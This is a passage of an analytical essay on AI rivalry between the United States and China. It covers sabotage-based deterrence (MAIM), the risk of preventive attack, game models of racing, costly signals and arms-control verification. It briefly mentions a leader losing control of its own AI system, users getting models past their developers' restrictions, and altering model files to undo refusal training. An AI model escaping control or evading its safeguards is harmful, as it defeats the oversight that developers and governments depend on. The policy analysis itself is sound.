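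Neither the talks nor the understanding limits how much AI capacity either country builds. Bessent said the two countries would continue to compete, and the new chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident that the United States is ahead. But Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before their trade truce expires.

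## Would a lead in AI invite attack before it is used?

American chip controls slow China's AI without violence, but harsher measures might follow if either country seemed close to superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, and that this threat would deter such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither nuclear power would attack because the other could still retaliate.

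The sabotage could begin with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. A rival would have reason to act even if it trusted the leader's intentions, since the leader might lose control of its own system. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because a large AI project is relatively easy to disrupt. They want governments to keep the arrangement stable by clarifying the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities, and distinguishing dangerous projects from ordinary uses of AI.

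For the threat to work, a rival has to notice the bid in time and be able to disrupt it. The leader has to believe that the rival would do so, and the conflict must not escalate into a war that neither wants. Researchers at RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have all criticised the idea. Delaney, who had earlier criticised MAIM with Peter Wildeford, collects their objections and the replies, including a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The paper assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and that China considers sabotage.

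### Noticing the bid

China would probably see much of the United States' technical progress in AI. Delaney doubts that American projects are secure enough to keep Chinese intelligence from following it. Even if AI systems began to automate AI research, he expects the acceleration to take months or years, which would give China time to respond. If the acceleration took much longer, the American lead might never become large enough to justify an attack.

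But China could misjudge what it saw. Influential people there seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might follow American progress closely and still dismiss its importance. It might also attack an ordinary commercial project because it could see a huge data centre but not what the chips were computing.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and to arrive in some fields well before others. The leader could also enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single increase seemed worth fighting over. Similarly, in the bargaining model, A never gained by attacking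 a rival whose power rose slowly enough.

Delaney answers that an unclear limit can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would. China could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show Washington roughly where China's limits were. This is reasonable, but both sides can see an aircraft cross a border, and the pilot can turn back within minutes. An AI project might take months to wind down, and the two governments might never agree on whether it had been dangerous.

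### Disrupting it

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks an attacker might not need to hit that many, because computing power is still very concentrated. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Those sites were close to Iran, and the two sides were already at war, so the attack is weak evidence of whether China would strike targets in Virginia or Texas in peacetime.

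The damage might not last, either. An attack on one data centre would not destroy copies of the model held elsewhere or the engineers' knowledge, much as bombing an enrichment plant leaves a country's nuclear scientists able to start again. The leader could move its work underground or spread it over many sites. Delaney expects this to be slow and expensive, which would help the rival catch up.

The value of a delay depends on the size of the lead. Suppose sabotage set the American project back six months. If China had been four months behind, it would now be two months ahead. If China had been two years behind, the United States would still lead by eighteen months and would have a strong reason to retaliate.

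A state that already had superintelligence might be able to block a rival's attack, which Mazarr says would give a fast enough leader a veto over MAIM. The rival would therefore have to attack earlier, while it still had to guess how close the project was. In Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programmes, the risk of war is likewise greatest just before the weapon is complete.

Making data centres harder to attack would undermine MAIM. Delaney notes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects, because rivals need to be able to see into them and disrupt them without bombs. But weak security would also make it easier for rivals and criminals to steal the models. Introducing strong security is risky too, because a rival that expects to lose its chance to sabotage a project has a reason to do it now.

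### Carrying out the threat

States already launch cyberattacks on each other without going to war. Missile strikes on American soil would be a drastic departure, and Delaney thinks China is much less likely to attempt them. If cyberattacks cause only short delays, this is a serious problem for MAIM, because the attacks most likely to stop a project are also the ones most likely to start a war.

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on what the attacker believes. Suppose A would lose 6 if B's project succeeded, 12 in a nuclear war, and 0.2 by carrying out sabotage, which would halve the project's chance of success. If A thinks the project has a 10 per cent chance of success, sabotage reduces A's expected loss from the project by 0.3, for a net gain of 0.1. A should then refrain if sabotage would add even 1 percentage point to the chance of nuclear war. If A is certain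 that the project would otherwise succeed, the net gain is 2.8, and A should accept an increase of up to about 23 percentage points in the chance of nuclear war.

Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Under mutual assured destruction neither side gained by attacking first, but MAIM relies on both being ready to do so. He and two RAND colleagues had warned earlier that this might produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watched the other so closely that a misreading could start a war.

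If China did attack, the United States would have to decide whether to stop its AI development. Delaney thinks that most Americans would care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage, and that the US government might accept a slowdown if China slowed too. But American leaders might see giving way as weakness, or decide that China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action.

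Delaney puts the chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment at about 70 per cent. If it did, he puts the chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down also at 60 per cent. Together these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would hold the United States back. Lowering each estimate by 10 percentage points would give 15 per cent, and raising each by the same amount would give 39 per cent.

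His calculation leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, in which the United States expects sabotage and so never makes the bid. He mentions this possibility but notes that the United States might just race less visibly. The threat would then increase secrecy and make timely warning less likely.

### What leaders would have to believe

In the working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered the same danger without assuming that states would attack. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and concluded that a preventive war over AGI was unlikely in absolute terms. RAND's final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion but discusses preventive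 "military action" instead of preventive war. That term can also cover a limited strike that does not lead to war.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the study's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). They are the expected shift in power, how well an attack would prevent it, what the attacker would lose by attacking, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands the rival might make once stronger, which is the commitment problem again.

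AI could rank high or low on the first of these variables. The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, leaders of countries that are behind may think they have time to catch up. On the second variable, an attack looks more useful if progress depends on a few large data centres, so the study recommends making them dispersed, hardened and redundant.

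The remaining variables depend less on the technology. Attacking a nuclear power is extremely dangerous whatever it is building. Whether leaders think conflict is inevitable depends on their whole relationship with the rival. Britain, on friendly terms with the United States, conceded naval parity to it, while Japan, on hostile terms, attacked it.

According to the study, leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and that force could prevent this without a general war. It is hard to believe both at once, because if AGI seems valuable enough to fight over, the country ahead in AI will probably fight hard to keep it.

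Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This is probably because a state with AGI would know how powerful the technology was and could use it to make an attack more effective. A state without AGI would be attacking a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast. A lead could therefore be most dangerous to the country that is behind. However, the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme while only the Americans had atomic bombs, though a few prominent people suggested it.

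#### Mueller on perception and reality

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, even if they are mistaken. A government that thinks its rival will soon be able to launch a disarming strike could attack first, even if Fearon is right that AI will not make such a strike possible.

So far there is little sign of such fear in Beijing. Mazarr says that, according to most reports, Chinese officials see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He adds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. These views could change quickly after a dramatic breakthrough.

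In RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to AGI, participants who thought AGI would give its first developer an advantage wanted a more aggressive response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). That response would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures, which might have shown that belief to be wrong. The exercises are weak evidence about what real leaders would do, since the participants did not have to live with the consequences.

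RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that when leaders do not know how large or how near the danger is, the pressure to attack might be especially strong, but the uncertainty might also discourage them from taking great risks.

Mueller describes three ways a state can avert an attack: protect its AI facilities so that an attack seems likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something that makes leaving them alone more attractive. Threats of retaliation work badly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Protection doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, which may be why several RAND researchers emphasise it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and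 to prepare to counter new AI weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

### Is a faster transition safer?

Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do and what they intend. A faster and more open race might be safer because it would give everyone a clearer and more consistent picture. She also suggests that AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

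Miles Brundage draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will worsen as AI becomes more capable. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

Kreps is right that a shorter transition leaves less time for mistakes, but each year of it could be more dangerous. If the chance that governments misread each other and start a war is 2 per cent each year, the total risk over ten years is about 18 per cent. A two-year transition would be safer only if its annual risk were below about 9.6 per cent, nearly five times that of the ten-year transition.

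Speed can also cause war even when nobody misreads anything, because it leaves less time for the concessions that kept the peace in the bargaining model. Kreps's argument supports openness more strongly than it supports speed. Rivals in a fast race also have more reason to hide what they are doing, so the transparency she wants may be hard to get.

### The race as a game

Whether two countries race depends on what each gains by going faster and what each fears from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither competes than if both do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a nuclear example. Building weapons costs 1, and a state that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build, each loses 1.

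*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies this idea to two countries that must choose between a cautious pace and an accelerated one. The country that gets AGI first receives F and the other receives S. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first, but if only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers.

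Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

(0.5 − x)(F − S) > c.

The left-hand side is what a country gains from its better chance of coming first. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 40, and a cautious country has a 20 per cent chance of coming first against an accelerating one. The gain is then 0.3 × 60 = 18. The table gives the expected payoffs for two values of the shared cost.

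| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 78 for it, 42 for the other | 63 for it, 27 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 60 each | 45 each |

When the cost is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. When the cost is 25, both countries prefer mutual caution, but each will be cautious only if it expects the other to be, and will otherwise accelerate. Abraham and her co-authors call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as Jervis's stag hunt.

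Acceleration remains attractive against an accelerating rival because the model counts the shared loss only once, so a country that joins a race already under way adds nothing to the danger. If joining instead raised the shared loss from 25 to 45, each country would get only 25 from joining, less than the 27 it would get by staying cautious. Each would then do better to be cautious whatever its rival did. Much therefore depends on whether two reckless projects are considerably more dangerous than one.

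In a version of the model with repeated decisions, each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. With a shared cost of 10, and no difference in earnings before AGI arrives, this threat can keep both countries cautious if the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below about 56 per cent. If a country that accelerated alone also earned 2 more in that round, the limit would fall to 50 per cent. The threat is therefore less effective once AGI seems imminent, and it depends on each country quickly noticing when the other accelerates.

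Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which both countries would rather show restraint together than race alone, but may race because neither trusts the other. The example above is a trust dilemma when the cost is 25. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, which many people use as a reason to race, and argue that the same assumption implies a race would be disastrous. A more decisive advantage gives rivals more reason to attack, and makes it more dangerous to lose control of the system or to let a few people control it.

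The model by Abraham and her co-authors does not settle whether these dangers would outweigh the advantage of coming first. A government would treat the race as a trust dilemma only if it believed in the dangers as well as the advantage. A government that expected a decisive advantage but thought it could manage the risks would still want to race alone.

MAIM can be added to this model as a penalty for any country that accelerates. With a shared loss of 10, an expected penalty above 8 would make mutual caution stable, turning the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. The expected penalty would have to exceed 18 to make caution the better choice even against an accelerating rival. If sabotage would mean a loss of 30 for the accelerating country, but it put the chance of sabotage at only one in four, the expected penalty would be 7.5, which is too low to make even mutual caution stable.

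This reasoning requires rivals to spare a country that shows restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a single-round prisoner's dilemma where cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Adding AI "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse, though severe enough shared risks can create conditions for cooperation. If the two countries would sabotage each other whether or not they raced, the threat of sabotage would give neither a reason to slow down.

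## Can a state show that it will not convert its capacity?

A threat of sabotage gives state B a reason to hold back only if state A can tell whether B is doing so. This is hard to tell when B's capacity is civilian and quick to convert.

A can learn more from B's restraint when conversion takes longer. If B would need five years to build an invasion fleet and has not started, A can be fairly sure of five years without an invasion, whatever B wants. Holding back would also delay a greedy B's conquests by years, so B's restraint is some evidence that it is not greedy. If B would need only a month, its inaction rules out an invasion only for that month, and a greedy B loses almost nothing by waiting for a better moment. A first cyberattack with an existing AI model might take days to prepare, so A can infer very little if B has not launched one.

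### Gestures that cost something

To convince A, B has to do something that a state planning to convert would not do. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that states can build trust through gestures that are worthwhile for a trustworthy state but too damaging for an untrustworthy one. Suppose B would gain 10 if A relaxed, whether B is greedy or only seeks security. If it scrapped most of its tanks, a security-seeking B would lose 4, because it would be less protected, and a greedy B would lose 15, because it would also give up its chance of conquest. Only the security-seeker would scrap them, so A could safely relax. But if B's car factories could replace the tanks within weeks, the greedy B's loss might fall to 5, and it would scrap its tanks too.

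Two Soviet troop cuts suggest that a reduction is more reassuring when other states would notice its reversal. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would discharge 1.2 million men, John Foster Dulles said he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs. Dulles was inclined to distrust anything Moscow did, but he had a point, because discharged soldiers become workers and trained reservists, so the cut turned some fielded forces back into latent potential. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev promised to cut 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe. Western governments found this more reassuring, partly because the tanks could not have returned unnoticed.

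A gesture large enough to convince a rival may also endanger the state that makes it. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, illustrates this problem with Khrushchev's and Gorbachev's policies and the Anglo-German naval race. He thinks a state can safely reveal peaceful motives only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. This excludes Jervis's doubly stable situation, where defence has the advantage and outsiders can tell it from offence. Montgomery argues that greedy states also buy defensive weapons when defence is stronger, so rivals learn little from seeing them, and a peaceful state has to give up a great deal to reveal its motives.

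Unused capacity rarely meets those conditions, since a factory is neither offensive nor defensive. B could prove its restraint by dismantling its factories, but it would lose its income and be unable to arm if A attacked. Montgomery's argument is weaker for states with nuclear weapons. Gorbachev could withdraw tanks without inviting an invasion, because NATO would still have faced thousands of Soviet warheads. A state seeking only security gave up fairly little by withdrawing them, while a conqueror would have given up a lot, as Kydd's argument requires.

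### Promising not to use dominance

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They see such a commitment as protection for the United States against preventive attack, rather than as a favour to China. The commitment would be narrow, since it would leave the United States free to use AI to grow richer or defend its allies.

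They give two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe. The first is the power-shift problem. A government's behaviour while others can still resist it is poor evidence of how it would behave once they could not, and a penalty that looks enormous now might look trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. The second is the type-shift problem, the familiar difficulty that a government cannot bind its successors. This is made worse because leaders may come to want more as more becomes possible.

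A signal can be costly in four ways. James Fearon distinguished sunk costs from tied hands in a 1997 article on how states signal their interests, and Kai Quek later added instalment costs and reducible costs.

| | B pays whatever it does later | B's later behaviour decides what it pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost falls now** | Sunk cost, such as money spent on building a foreign base | Reducible cost, such as a deposit that B gets back if it keeps its promise |
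| **Cost falls later** | Instalment cost, such as the upkeep of the base | Tied hands, such as the loss of reputation if B breaks its promise |

Sunk and instalment costs cannot show that a state is restrained if reassuring its rival would let an aggressive state gain dominance. Suppose war would cost each side 10, and A will attack unless B reassures it. Dominance would be worth 50 to an aggressive B and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained B would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive B would pay up to 60, because it would also gain dominance. An aggressive B would therefore pay any price that a restrained B would accept, so A learns nothing from seeing B pay it. Spreading the price over several years does not help, because B still owes it whether or not it keeps its promise not to convert its capacity.

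Tied hands and reducible costs work differently, by penalizing B only if it uses its dominance against A. If the penalty is more than 50, even an aggressive B does better to leave A alone. A still does not know which kind of government it faces, but either kind would leave it alone. In Patell and Guest's model, these signals can also reveal B's type, but only if an aggressive B would rather fight at once than hold dominance without using it.

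It is hard to find a large enough penalty for breaking the promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but a dominant state might not need those dealings. Patell and Guest think the United States would still lose something by ruling as a hated hegemon, but that this loss alone probably wouldn't make the promise credible.

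The United States could back its promise with a deposit, which would not depend on anyone's disapproval. It could put a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The deposit would never have to be returned, so there would be no date after which the United States was free to attack. But by the time it wanted to break its promise, the chips might be worth too little to matter, and a dominant United States might take them back by force before the host could act.

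The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provides a precedent for an automatic penalty. UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September but did not bring Iran back into compliance. Such a penalty would be much harder to impose on a state that no coalition could resist.

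Changes of government make the problem worse. Suppose the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government, and A would lose 100 if B dominated it but 10 in a war now. A should hold off only if it puts the chance that B will turn aggressive below 10 per cent. If each American election had a 5 per cent chance of producing such a government, the cumulative chance would pass 10 per cent at the third election. A sufficiently large penalty would bind later governments too, unless they valued dominance more than their predecessors did or found a way to cancel the penalty.

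### When modest reassurance is enough

These calculations assume that B is certain to gain the power to dominate A. Real governments would doubt this. They might question whether AI can make any state dominant, whether the United States will be the first to become dominant, and whether it would use its advantage against them. Patell and Guest conclude that, given such doubts, the United States might need to change its rivals' expectations only slightly to keep them from attacking.

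Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that dominance is possible, a 50 per cent chance that B would achieve it if so, and a 60 per cent chance that B would then use it against A. A's expected loss from waiting is 12, slightly more than the 10 it would lose in a war. B can prevent an attack by lowering A's estimate of the chance that B would use its dominance from 60 per cent to just under 50. If B were certain to achieve dominance, it would have to bring that estimate below 10 per cent.

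Modest gestures can help, but mainly when a rival is already close to attacking, because the same doubts make an attack less likely even without reassurance. These gestures may also stop working as AI improves. If A came to believe that dominance was 80 per cent likely to be possible, B would have to convince A that the chance of B abusing its power was below 25 per cent, and it might have little time to do so. Rivals would find a temporary American lead easier to accept, since America's promise not to abuse its power would have to hold only until they caught up.

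Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures that would be too weak on their own. American officials could hold regular talks with China, which would give Beijing fresh evidence about each new government's aims. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, making it harder for one person to break the promise.

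Such a law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation only for combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over within hours, so the bill might not have covered it. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire if rivals took them as a sign that the weapons were nearly ready.

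### Ruling conversion out, and proving it

The United States could go further and try to make itself unable to dominate its rivals. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. American developers might build AI systems that could not design decisive new weapons or would always refuse to. If rivals could confirm this, they would not need to trust American intentions.

Nobody can build an AI model today that reliably refuses every request for a weapon, since users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. Even a model that did refuse might discover a material or a manufacturing method that made better weapons possible. It might also help build a successor without these limits. To prevent that, developers would have to make each generation of AI pass its restrictions on to the next, which could make mistakes in those restrictions impossible to correct.

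Rivals would also have to verify the guarantee. Nuclear inspectors need to establish that a country's declared material is what the country says it is, and that the country has no undeclared material. AI inspectors would have to establish that a country's known systems could not or would not help it dominate others, and that it had no secret systems.

Nuclear inspectors can often settle the first question with instruments. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Experts on both sides could check the readings against an objective standard. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models,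 but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods for doing so cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

An AI model is also easier to change after an inspection than a stock of uranium. Turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes centrifuges and time. Anyone who has a model's file can cheaply alter it to answer requests it was trained to refuse, so inspectors would have to show that nobody had changed the model since they tested it.

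Secret capacity has been a problem for nuclear inspectors too. Iraq ran a hidden enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Finding hidden AI systems might require tracking large numbers of chips throughout the United States, most of them in commercial use. Very large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors would be more likely to detect a secret attempt to train a leading model than a secret copy of an existing one.

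Inspectors can establish what a state has, but not what it will do next. In Iran, their measurements showed how short the country's breakout time had become. Accurate information reassures a rival only if the rival can tolerate the capacity it reveals. It can also help an attacker choose targets, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

### Changing the situation instead

If B cannot prove its intentions, the two states may still be able to make them matter less.

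| Proposal | What it would change | What rivals would have to verify |
|---|---|---|
| AI cartel | Distinguishability | That military systems carry agreed marks and unmarked systems stay civilian |
| Weapons that can only defend | Distinguishability and the offence-defence balance | That the weapons' locks work and no unlocked ones exist |
| Slower conversion | Conversion time | That B has not quietly restored the steps it removed |
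| AGI Rideout | How well a state can withstand and answer an attack | Nothing, though each state must test its own defences |
| Mutual limits | How much capacity a state can convert | Chips, data centres and training runs, including secret ones |

#### An AI cartel

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the leading AI states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinct from civilian AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and networks, and require them to explain their decisions in a way people can check. States outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy military AI from its members. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets.

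Long-range rockets are an encouraging precedent, but one that may not apply to AI. In the 1960s the two superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos at remote sites, while space launchers still stood above ground, so outsiders could easily tell them apart. Armed forces chose silos to protect the missiles from attack. They have no similar reason to keep AI on special hardware, and may prefer commercial chips, which are cheaper.

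The cartel's main weakness is that a state can cheat by leaving the watermark off. B might mark every military system it admits to having and still be able to use a civilian model to attack A's power grid. The rules would make some deception riskier, because an unmarked system in a weapon would be clear evidence of a violation, while today it would prove nothing. Vaynman and Volpe make a similar point about Iran, which found it harder to hide its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections. Even so, the cartel would reveal more about the forces a state has fielded than about its latent capacity.

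#### Weapons that can only defend

*Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on the AI arms race, proposes that rivals use advanced AI to design and build huge numbers of verifiably defensive weapons. It assigns each state a payoff of 95 for mutual security, 100 for winning a contest for dominance and minus 100 for losing one. With these payoffs, a state should prefer the contest only if it is more than 97.5 per cent sure of winning. The numbers are illustrative, but many governments might accept the ranking if they believed mutual security was possible.

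Patell and Guest point out that a weapon that fires only after an attack has to detect one, and its owner could feed it false data to unlock it for a first strike. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory is easier to build, because it only has to detect its own location. With either design, the rival must also be sure that the owner has no ordinary missiles in reserve. The proposal also relies on extremely capable AI, so the period before such AI exists would remain dangerous, as each side would fear that the other would get it first.

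#### Slower conversion

B could instead slow its conversion to give A time to respond. The 2015 agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time by limiting the country to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and about 5,000 working centrifuges for enrichment. Inspectors could count the machines and weigh the uranium.

A state with many drones could store the explosives in separate depots, where inspectors could see if anyone removed them. It could also keep AI models off the networks that control its weapons. The Washington agreements of 1922 relied on a similar idea when they barred the United States from fortifying its Pacific islands.

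This approach works least well where conversion is fastest. To launch a cyberattack, B only has to give an existing model new instructions, without first emptying a depot. B also needs time to convert for its own defence, so it would be reluctant to slow its conversion unless A did the same.

#### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy would make a country better able to survive whatever its rival builds. If A's power companies could repair software flaws within hours and keep running without their main computers, A could wait longer before reacting to B's capacity. A could make these changes without B's permission or inspectors in B's data centres. Mazarr's similar proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal American and Chinese pledges not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that there is too little trust for pledges to work alone.

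Resilience reassures the country that has it more than it reassures its rivals. If the United States protected its AI industry so well that nobody could disrupt it, China would lose one means of punishing the United States for abusing its lead. In the Kreps volume, Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot maximize both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. He adds that many protective measures give a state little extra power to attack, so they should alarm rivals less than new weapons would. Companies may resist these measures because spare capacity and dispersed facilities cost money. If AI made possible an attack that no preparation could withstand, state A would be wrong to wait.

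#### Mutual limits

Both countries could agree to limit their largest training runs or their total number of AI chips. This would most directly address the fear of capacity itself. But as in Schelling's disarmed world, even a small violation would matter if a short lead could be decisive, so inspectors would have to find hidden data centres quickly as well as count the declared ones.

Negotiations might also be too slow. The first Soviet-American talks on limiting strategic weapons took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, and AI developers now release several generations of models in that time. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and recommend starting with measures that make each side's military AI more transparent. Even reliable verification would not guarantee lasting limits. The United States and Russia had counted each other's nuclear weapons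 for decades, but they let New START, the last treaty limiting those weapons, expire in February 2026.
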